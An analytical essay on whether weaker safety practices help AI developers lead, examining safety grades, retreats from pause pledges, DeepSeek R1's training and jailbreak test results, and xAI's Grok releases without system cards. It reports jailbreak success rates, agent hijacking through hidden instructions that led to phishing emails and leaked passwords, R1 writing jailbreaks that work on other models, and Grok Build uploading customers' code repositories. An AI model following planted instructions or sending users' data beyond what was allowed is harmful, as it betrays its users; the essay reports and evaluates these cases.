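| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 1.32 | $0.26 | 154.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 0.65 | $0.31 | 153.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 0.88 | $0.32 | 152.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Not graded | $0.94 | 157.3 |
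| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 2.28 | $1.04 | 161.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.66 | $2.75 | 162.5 |

A task on Claude Fable 5 costs almost nine times as much as a task on GLM-5.2. If customers sent nine tasks in ten to GLM-5.2 and one to Fable 5, Anthropic would still receive almost half the money. The company with the most usage therefore may not have the most revenue.

The market version of the claim holds only if companies' carelessness is what makes their popular models cheap. The table gives little support for that. The cheapest of these models comes from OpenAI, which has the second-best safety grade, and that model has a higher ECI than the three next-cheapest.

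Axios reports that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model. Businesses use cheap systems for routine programming, summaries and customer service, and save premium models for their hardest problems. They seem to choose based on capability for hard tasks and price for easy ones. Safety may still matter to some of them, since Mistral's sales pitch is that businesses can build their own controls.

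Purchases can't show whether buyers choose a model for its safety or its capability, because the most capable models also come from the most cautious companies. Researchers could separate these motives by asking buyers how much more they would pay for the safer of two equally capable models. Asking only whether safety matters would be nearly worthless, since hardly anyone would answer no.

### Companies whose grades changed

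Comparing each company with its own past controls for fixed differences between companies, such as nationality. Eight companies received grades in both December 2025 and July 2026. The table shows how much each company's grade changed and how much its best model's score rose.

| Company | Safety grade, Winter 2025 | Safety grade, Summer 2026 | Change | Rise in ECI, November 8 to June 3 | Rise in ECI, June 3 to September 1 |
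|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 19.5 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | 4.3 | 5.9 |

Meta was the only company whose grade rose, and its models improved most. The grades of xAI and DeepSeek fell most, and their models improved least up to June. The rank correlation between the change in grade and the rise in ECI up to June was 0.88, above the threshold of about 0.74 for statistical significance with eight companies. The correlation was −0.33 over the following three months, but 0.90 over the whole period from November to September.

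This is better evidence against the claim than the comparison between companies, but the grades are an unreliable measure of change. The governance grades of xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all dropped from D to F at the same time, which suggests that the graders had become stricter. Two experts had left the panel and one had joined. A stricter panel would make the weaker companies look less careful than before, even if they had changed nothing.

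Only 0.07 points separated Meta and xAI in December, before Meta rose in the ranking and xAI fell. Meta then reported more internal and external tests, published a more detailed safety framework, and extended its rewards for finding flaws to catastrophic risks. It also answered the institute's survey this time, while xAI did not, so some of the change reflects how much each company disclosed.

Meta's case also suggests that a company may become more cautious as it catches up, because its models become more dangerous. In November its best model was Llama 4 Maverick, which was 17 points behind the leader and unlikely to add much to the dangers that stronger models already posed. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was far more capable, so Meta had more dangers to test for.

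### The weakened pledges to pause

All four of the companies with the best grades have retreated from promises to pause at certain danger thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe the changes as follows:

- Anthropic replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.
- OpenAI's updated framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behavior.
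- Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta also retreated from its commitments to pause.

Anthropic's stated reason is that less careful developers would otherwise set the pace, and OpenAI's clause implies similar reasoning. Still, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. But each would act only if several well-funded companies, in China as well as the United States, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of them defined what would start or end a pause.

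The reviewers object that conditions like these defeat the purpose of a commitment. They expect a race to the bottom, because if every company may relax its rules when a competitor has weaker ones, the least careful company sets the standard for all. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The grades barely reflect this criticism, and Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the edition that criticized the retreat, because the rest of the framework had become more detailed.

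In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause under certain conditions, and in June it took the lead on the ECI. Dropping the promise can hardly explain why its next model was better. Anthropic had never had to pause under the promise and kept its existing protections, so the change freed no chips or staff and saved no testing time.

Pressure from competitors fits the timing better. In February, OpenAI's best model was 1.2 points ahead of Anthropic's, or about a month at the recent rate of progress. Google was 1.6 points behind OpenAI, and xAI was 4.1 points behind. When Anthropic made its original promise in September 2023, it was about five points behind OpenAI, or roughly ten months at the slower rate of progress then. A company gives up little by promising to pause when the dangerous models are years away and a competitor is ahead, but it gives up much more once it is close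 to both the lead and the thresholds.

This resembles the 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which close competition makes even the strongest team reduce its precautions, except that Anthropic was second when it changed its policy. The pledges don't allow a direct test of whether restraint would have made any company lose the lead, because no frontier company kept an unconditional promise and then had to act on it.

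## DeepSeek's R1 and the models that followed it

People who argue that carelessness helps AI developers get ahead often point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics tests, although DeepSeek had fewer and weaker chips and had published no safety framework. R1 would be the clearest case for the claim if its strength or low price came from a lack of safety work.

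### What DeepSeek published about safety

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described how DeepSeek trained R1 and how the model scored on tests of ability. The paper's January version had no section on safety and reported no safety tests.

In September 2025, the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with a long safety report. DeepSeek tested R1 on six public safety benchmarks and on 1,120 of its own questions, in Chinese and English, about subjects such as discrimination, crime and self-harm. It also translated its questions into 50 languages and combined them with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

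The report describes a filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. If a user's request contains a listed keyword, the filter sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which judges whether to withdraw the answer. People who download R1 don't get this filter, and DeepSeek advises them to build a similar one.

| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers under jailbreak |
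|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

DeepSeek concluded that R1 without the filter is moderately safe, about as safe as GPT-4o. That is fair for plain questions but not for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. The figures for the American models include any filters their companies use, so they are best compared with R1 on DeepSeek's own service. There R1 had the lowest rate of unsafe answers under jailbreak, mostly because the service refused 87% of the requests. A downloaded copy doesn't include the filter, and without it R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the jailbreak requests.

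These tests measured whether R1 declines harmful requests, not how much it could help someone build a weapon. DeepSeek also took some of the benchmark scores from a public website in April 2025, three months after R1's release, so those scores can't have influenced the launch.

Still, DeepSeek let outsiders examine its work more closely than most rivals do. CGTN (2025) reports that Nature called R1 the first major language model to go through formal peer review. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said that without such openness "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not."

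### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. Much of this kind of model consists of many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token.

DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3-Base. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many. The estimate for V3-Base is about one thirtieth of the computing threshold in California's SB 53.

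The saving comes from the mixture-of-experts architecture, and a developer can test such a model for dangers as thoroughly as any other. Removing dangerous texts from the training data would have taken some work, but DeepSeek was already filtering on a large scale. It removed about six million texts in mathematics alone to keep test questions out of the data.

Reinforcement learning then turned the base model into a strong reasoner. DeepSeek used problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward r, which for a mathematics answer is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the others:

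A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

DeepSeek adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive A more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets an A of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If 12 are correct, each correct one gets only +0.6, so the model learns most from rare successes. The usual method needs a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO doesn't need this second model, which saves chips and memory.

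DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base without any example answers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students. DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct answers and the right format, so it had no safety training. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and trained it on a few thousand readable examples. It then used reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 further examples, and finished with reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests. DeepSeek did some safety training, since 12,000 of the reinforcement learning questions, roughly 8%, were about harmlessness.

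The scores from each stage give a rough test of whether safety training made the model weaker. In the last stage, which included training on general requests, R1's score rose from 78.1% to 79.8% on AIME and from 64.6% to 65.9% on a programming benchmark. Its accuracy on a set of factual questions in Chinese fell from 66.9% to 63.7%, as would be expected if it had learned to refuse more questions. R1 did worse than R1-Zero on some tests, including a science benchmark (71.5% against 75.8%), but most of that loss appeared right after training on the first readable examples, before the last stage. DeepSeek changed several things at once in the last stage, so other gains could hide a small loss from safety training.

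DeepSeek found that rewarding a small model for sticking to one language slightly lowered its coding results. It accepted the loss because the answers were easier to read.

The final ingredient was efficient use of chips. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800s, a weaker version of Nvidia's H100 made for China under American export controls. Guo and colleagues put the cost of turning V3-Base into R1 at $294,000:

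| Step | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

This doesn't include the base model, which cost about $6 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Salaries and failed experiments would raise the total further.

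These figures also suggest roughly what DeepSeek could have saved by doing less safety work. If every question took the same amount of computing, the 12,000 questions about harmlessness cost about $6,500. Ten times as many would have cost $65,000, or about 1% of DeepSeek's computing costs for V3-Base and R1 together. This estimate leaves out the specialists and time that careful testing before release requires, but such testing wouldn't have made the model less capable.

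### What outside testers found

Researchers began trying to get harmful answers from R1 within days of its release. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes an early test in which R1 blocked none of 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and calls the result alarming. Fifty prompts is a small sample, however. In DeepSeek's own HarmBench test, R1 scored 35% for safety without the filter, and the company attributed the low score largely to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics.

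*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini, and that R1's unsafe answers were more detailed. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. It also found that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on models from Google and Meta.

The comparison with V3 could support the claim, since the change from V3 to R1 improved reasoning and reduced safety. But the loss of safety may have been avoidable. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports that extra safety training made the smaller models distilled from R1 refuse harmful requests more reliably without reducing their reasoning ability. The result may not hold for the full R1, which is about ten times as large as the largest distilled model.

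In September 2025, the US government's CAISI ran a broader evaluation comparing R1, a May update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1 with four American models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, yet it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

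CAISI also tested agents for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while it works. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. A business that wants an agent to handle its email has a commercial reason to avoid a model like this.

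In the announcement, the US commerce secretary said the report showed American dominance, so CAISI had an interest in the outcome. But its findings on jailbreaks are consistent with DeepSeek's own tests, in which R1 without its filter failed 86% of the time.

DeepSeek's later models are much better at refusing harmful requests made directly. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested V4 Pro for FAR.AI in May 2026, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4 Pro refused every direct request, but under three simple attacks it complied with 98% to 100% of requests in every area and answered nearly as capably as usual.

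The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work. One was a jailbreak already published for the earlier V3.2, which worked unchanged on V4 Pro. DeepSeek could have found this weakness before release by trying a known attack. That is among the cheapest safety tests, so skipping it can't have saved the company much time or money.

Struppek and colleagues attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own paid service for software developers. So the filter described in Nature, which had stopped almost all jailbreaks of R1, either didn't cover that service or didn't work against these attacks.

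### What DeepSeek gained and where it met resistance

R1 made DeepSeek famous. According to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*, rival companies held crisis meetings, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17% on January 27, 2025, because investors feared that cheap models would reduce demand for chips. By September, R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models on platforms like Hugging Face had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

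Other companies also build on DeepSeek's work. Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that Nvidia has long relied on DeepSeek models to train its Nemotron models. Downloads bring DeepSeek no direct income, though, and a developer can get them by releasing a model's weights whether or not it has tested the model.

Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app within two weeks of R1's release, and Australia barred it from government devices in February 2025. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security excluded DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. The Italian and Australian decisions concerned personal data and national security, so more testing for dangerous capabilities probably wouldn't have prevented them.

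Investors still backed DeepSeek, which raised its first outside money in 2026, about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) at a valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion. Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). DeepSeek then sought another 50 billion yuan, but investor demand surged after it released a new model. By November, the second round had reached 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion), according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*.

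This money can't explain R1, which came out more than a year earlier. The timing suggests investors responded to better models, and DeepSeek's F in the AI Safety Index evidently didn't deter them.

### DeepSeek's position since R1

R1 was never clearly the best model available. It narrowly beat o1 on AIME (79.8% to 79.2%) but trailed it on science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%). Four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Gemini model in an Arena ranking that adjusts for answer style. Raschka places R1 at 130 days behind the frontier on the Progress Index. OpenAI had released its first o1 models 130 days before R1, on September 12, 2024.

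DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 in the spring of 2025 and released V3.1 in August. In CAISI's September evaluation, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. One American model performed similarly to V3.1 and cost 35% less on average. In December, DeepSeek (2025) introduced V3.2 as a reasoning model built for agents.

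DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, though eight months behind the frontier. CAISI and Raschka measure lag with different tests, so that figure doesn't prove that DeepSeek had fallen further behind since R1. Over the summer, DeepSeek rose from eighth to sixth among the nine graded companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

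The company's recent progress has been mainly in price and efficiency. V4.1-Flash, released on September 10, uses only 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek said the model beat Kimi K3 on several benchmarks, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). Brand and Lambert found that an October update offered the best performance for its price on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. But at the time, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the top open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's ranking, and by December 3 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on the Progress Index.

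On November 13, DeepSeek began offering software developers services including web search, speech recognition and "model safety". The safety service may be a version of the filter in DeepSeek's own chatbot. If so, businesses that use DeepSeek's models can now add a protection that the company once only advised them to build.

### Carelessness or efficiency

With R1, DeepSeek got close to the frontier while publishing very little about safety. The capability version of the claim also requires that a lack of safety work helped it get there, and the training record gives little sign of that. The mixture-of-experts design, checkable rewards and GRPO would all have worked just as well in a company that tested its models for months. Rivals also allege that DeepSeek trained on their models' outputs, which would be a different shortcut from skipping safety work.

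The market version has a better case, because the launch date mattered. If DeepSeek had spent six more weeks on tests, R1 would have come out in early March 2025, 172 days behind the frontier instead of 130. OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model than o1, on January 31, so R1 would have looked less remarkable by March and might not have shaken the stock market. DeepSeek may therefore have gained attention by releasing R1 quickly. The delay is much less likely to have lost DeepSeek most of its 10.9 million downloads, since o3-mini's weights were not available to download.

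Low prices are weaker evidence for the market version. Brand and Lambert cite estimates that up to 90% of DeepSeek's token revenue is gross profit, because the software that runs its models is efficient. At that margin, each dollar of sales costs ten cents to serve. A safety filter that doubled this cost would still leave 80 cents of gross profit, so DeepSeek could afford one without raising its prices.

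The other reading is that DeepSeek caught up efficiently because it was short of chips. This fits its methods better, since GRPO and the mixture-of-experts design both save computing power. If weak precautions were a large advantage, one would also expect DeepSeek to have pulled ahead at some point in the following 22 months, but it never did.

But the chip shortage also makes DeepSeek a poor test of the claim. It might have led the frontier with the same weak safeguards if it had had as many chips as OpenAI, so its lag doesn't prove that carelessness gives no advantage. The estimate of what DeepSeek saved is more informative than its rank. Limiting R1's safety training probably saved it about 1% or less on computing, far too little to explain how it nearly caught up with OpenAI.

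## xAI's Grok releases without system cards

The claim that less cautious developers lead the frontier fits Elon Musk's xAI best. Unlike DeepSeek, xAI has so many chips that it rents some to its competitors. Its Grok 4, released without a system card, took first place on a widely quoted index in July 2025. The company also has an F for safety, and its safeguards were the cheapest to break among those of the four companies FAR.AI tested by attacking them.

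xAI also rose quickly. It launched the first beta of Grok on November 3, 2023, according to *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet*. That was almost eight months after GPT-4, and xAI needed only 20 months more to reach the top of the index. A supporter of the claim would say that it made up time by launching each model as soon as it worked and leaving the safety documents for later.

The table compares launch dates with card dates for selected releases. The dates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 come from xAI's news page. Grok 4's score of 73 is from an older version of the Intelligence Index and is not comparable with the 2026 scores.

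| Model | Launch | System card | Standing at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Grok beta | November 3, 2023 | None | OpenAI led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) |
| Grok 3 beta | February 19, 2025 | None at launch | OpenAI led the ECI |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 2025, 23 to 53 days later | First on the Intelligence Index (73), 0.6 points behind the leader on the ECI |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | November 17, 2025 | OpenAI led the ECI |
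| Grok 4.20 beta | February 17, 2026 | April 7, 2026, 49 days later | OpenAI led the ECI |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026, 6 days later | Fourth on the Intelligence Index (54) |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | Level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index (61), behind two Claude models |

The gap between Grok 4.20's beta release and its system card may be misleading, because xAI could have treated the beta as a trial and published the card for the finished product. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, hacking and manipulation, so by then xAI was at least reporting on the main dangers.

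### Grok 4 and the first card

In a post collected in *Test Information Space*, Artificial Analysis called Grok 4 the leading AI model. Grok 4 scored 73 points, against 70 for both OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By giving the firm early access, xAI had made time for outsiders to test the model's capabilities before the launch.

Days earlier, an older version of Grok had praised Hitler on xAI's social network, X, and called itself "MechaHitler". Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the affair "completely irresponsible". Barak complained that xAI had published no system card and no results from dangerous-capability tests. He wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, which even DeepSeek's R1 sometimes gave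 only after a jailbreak, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems with their safety reports, but said they at least did some testing before release and wrote down what they found. Both critics work for competitors of xAI, and Barak admitted hesitating to comment for that reason.

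Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had run some dangerous-capability tests. But he gave no results, and xAI did not answer when asked whether a system card existed, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Nolan notes that xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its risk assessments.

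If Hendrycks is right, xAI skipped only the publication, which saves some staff time but no computing power. If Barak's suspicion is right, xAI may also have skipped safety training, which saves more and could make the model less likely to refuse requests. An anonymous tester on the forum LessWrong found no meaningful guardrails on Grok 4. That suggests little safety training, but it doesn't show whether xAI tested for dangers, because a company can measure them carefully and still train a model to refuse almost nothing.

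xAI published its first model card in August 2025, together with its first finished safety framework. The framework's main test for loss of control was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

Even this limit didn't stop xAI from releasing a model that exceeded it. A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, whose card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI argued that the model was weaker than Grok 4 and that people would use it mainly for programming. Drew concluded in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the release violated the company's policy.

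### Grok 4.5 and California's law

By the end of 2025, SB 53 was about to require reports like these in California. xAI (2025) said that its new safety framework, dated December 30, complied with the law. On July 8, 2026, xAI launched Grok 4.5 without a system card. The Midas Project argued that this may have broken SB 53. The Center for AI Safety reported the argument, although its director had advised xAI.

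The card appeared on July 14. If the law requires the report at launch, publishing it six days late is still a violation, though it seems minor. The maximum penalty is also small. Legislators had cut it from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

xAI has also taken California to court. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes a campaigner who thinks the company will probably lose, but who fears that a victory would endanger transparency laws in three states.

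SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published under the name xAI now uses, says its main purpose is to detail the model's capabilities, but it also includes safety results. Under a broad set of jailbreaks, Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73% of the requests it should have refused. FAR.AI nevertheless found, for $58, an attack that worked in every area it tested. Both results can be correct, because the company averaged over many attacks and FAR.AI searched for the best one, but one working attack is enough for someone who wants dangerous help.

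The first version of the card also had a misleading comparison. On CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, it listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 0% because the model had refused every task, so Grok 4.5 came first with 80.4%. On July 20, SpaceXAI used figures from its competitors' system cards to replace the zero with 78.1% and add two stronger models, which put Grok 4.5 third.

xAI presents its lighter restrictions as an advantage. The card promises not to restrict "any legitimate use case" and never to switch a user to another model without notice. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused two of 29 tasks in a test of AI development work. If customers chose Grok for this reason, the market version of the claim would gain real support. But the features that xAI and Musk advertised most were speed, token efficiency and price.

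### Grok 4.6 arrived with a card

xAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12, 35 days after Grok 4.5, and its card is dated the same day. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61 points, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, one point behind Claude Fable 5 and two behind the leader, Claude Opus 5. Grok 4.6 cost $0.84 per task, the same as Kimi K3, which scored slightly lower.

Grok 4.6 was the best model tested on some kinds of work. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a score of 15.8% on a demanding test of legal work, against 11.7% for Claude Opus 5, and a narrow lead in answering questions about office documents. Grok 4.6 did much worse than Opus 5 on very long programming tasks, completing 31.9% to Opus 5's 50%. Kimi K3's strength had been similarly uneven a month earlier.

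The card is almost twice as long as the one for Grok 4.5, though xAI corrected its results for hacking, self-harm and honesty five days later. Of xAI's 2026 releases, the one it documented on time came closest to the frontier. This shows that xAI could publish a card at launch and keep to a fast schedule, but one release isn't enough to establish that documentation helps.

In August, Musk predicted that xAI's next model, Grok 4.7, would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reported that the model would have 2.1 trillion parameters and launch around September 12. xAI did not lead either of the next two available rankings, in September and December.

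### Where xAI's money comes from

Few developers have had as much money as xAI. PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) values xAI at $230 billion in its January 2026 funding round and at $250 billion when SpaceX bought it a month later. Anthropic was worth $380 billion that February and OpenAI $840 billion. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) describes the combined company's stock market listing in June as the largest on record. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) reports that SpaceX used an option to buy Cursor, which makes programming software, shortly after the listing.

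| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI raises its Series C funding round | $6 billion |
| March 2025 | xAI buys X with its own shares | $33 billion |
| January 2026 | xAI raises its Series E funding round | $20 billion |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | $250 billion |
| June 2026 | SpaceX takes up its option on Cursor | $60 billion |

Much of xAI's current income comes from competitors that rent its computing power. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reports that Google pays $920 million a month and Anthropic about $1.25 billion. These amounts are uncertain because the article appears to be machine-written and cites no company accounts, but Axios' *Scoop* confirms that xAI leases capacity to both companies. If the amounts are right, xAI earns enough from these leases in about 20 minutes to pay the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

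Park adds that rent makes up more than 95% of xAI's revenue. That would leave at most $114 million a month for everything else, or about $1.4 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue in August was more than 45 times that. The $114 million looks too low if it has to include advertising on X, so it is only a rough guide to Grok's sales. If it is close, Grok has a much smaller market share than its test scores would suggest, and most of xAI's income doesn't depend on how carefully it tests Grok.

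### What the public failures cost

xAI apologized for the antisemitic posts of July 2025. After launching Grok 4 it found more trouble, because the new model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When someone asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes. These repairs were cheap, and investors valued the company at $230 billion six months later.

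Business customers may be less forgiving. In July 2026, a researcher found that Grok Build, xAI's programming assistant, was sending customers' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company promised to delete the data, but customers whose code contained passwords may have had to replace those passwords. This happened within a week of the launch of Grok 4.5, which xAI was selling mainly to programmers.

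The engineer Addy Osmani was impressed by Grok 4.5 but used it only for fast, cheap work where mistakes matter less. He wrote in a blog post that he would use it more widely if xAI published more safety information. One blog post is weak evidence about the market, but it describes one way that skipping a system card could lose a company its most valuable customers.

Daily users of the Grok app fell 28% between April and early July 2026, according to data cited in PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*. The antisemitic posts are an unlikely cause, since they came nine months before the decline began. Grok's model was also much weaker than its competitors' that spring, which could explain the loss by itself.

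The legal consequences are still unknown because the lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon are recent. A system card about weapons and hacking might not have prevented the sexualized images that led to the lawsuits.

### How many days the missing cards could have saved

The gap between a model's launch and the release of its system card is a rough upper limit on the time xAI saved by not waiting for the card. For Grok 4.5, the gap was six days. The true saving was probably smaller, because xAI could have written the card during the ten days of private use before launch. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reports that the two companies had been using the model since at least June 28.

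Repeating tests also makes model cards quicker to produce. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes its tests as largely similar to those for Grok 4, and a company that runs the same tests each time mostly has to update the numbers. SpaceXAI now says that it tests for biological and other dangers before each release. If so, skipping the card saves only the writing and checking, which did not delay the launch of Grok 4.6.

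Launching Grok 4.5 six days later, with a card, would hardly have changed its position. Artificial Analysis reported in *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) that the model entered the Intelligence Index in fourth place. OpenAI made the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol publicly available the next day, so launching without a card gained xAI one day in fourth place. xAI's score rose by five points in the 35 days between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. At that rate, delaying every release by six days would have left xAI less than one point lower on average.

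Grok 4 is the better case for the claim. It probably kept first place on the Intelligence Index for 29 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. xAI has never led the ECI, so these four weeks on one index are its only overall lead. That is not a trivial length of time, since Google DeepMind has spent only 39 days in first place on the ECI. If xAI had delayed Grok 4 until its system card came out in August, it might have missed the lead.

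But xAI didn't have to be that slow. If it had given outside testers two to three weeks, the most that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have allowed, and written the system card during that time, Grok 4 would have launched between July 23 and July 30 and led for 8 to 15 days. Skipping that work would then have roughly doubled or more than tripled the lead without improving the model. This supports the market version of the claim, at least for publicity, but doesn't change the case for the capability version.

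### Chips, capital and Cursor

xAI's weak precautions also fail to explain why its position changed so much. After Grok 4's month in first place, the company dropped back into what Axios calls the second tier, and it returned in the summer of 2026. Its precautions were weak throughout. Something else must account for most of the fall and the recovery.

Model size is one possible explanation for Grok 4.5's performance. It has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as the model running Grok on X when xAI finished training Grok 4.5. xAI trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026). xAI had already used Colossus, its own supercomputer, for Grok 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025). Skipping safety tests would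 not have enabled a company without such data centers to train either model.

Cursor supplied a record of how programmers work with AI, which money alone couldn't quickly buy. Grok 4.5 was trained on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", according to So (2026) in *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model*. It scored 16 points higher on the Intelligence Index than xAI's previous model, Grok 4.3, and was especially strong at programming and office work. Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, also credits the partnership. Because Grok 4.5 was also larger than Grok 4.3, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the Cursor data.

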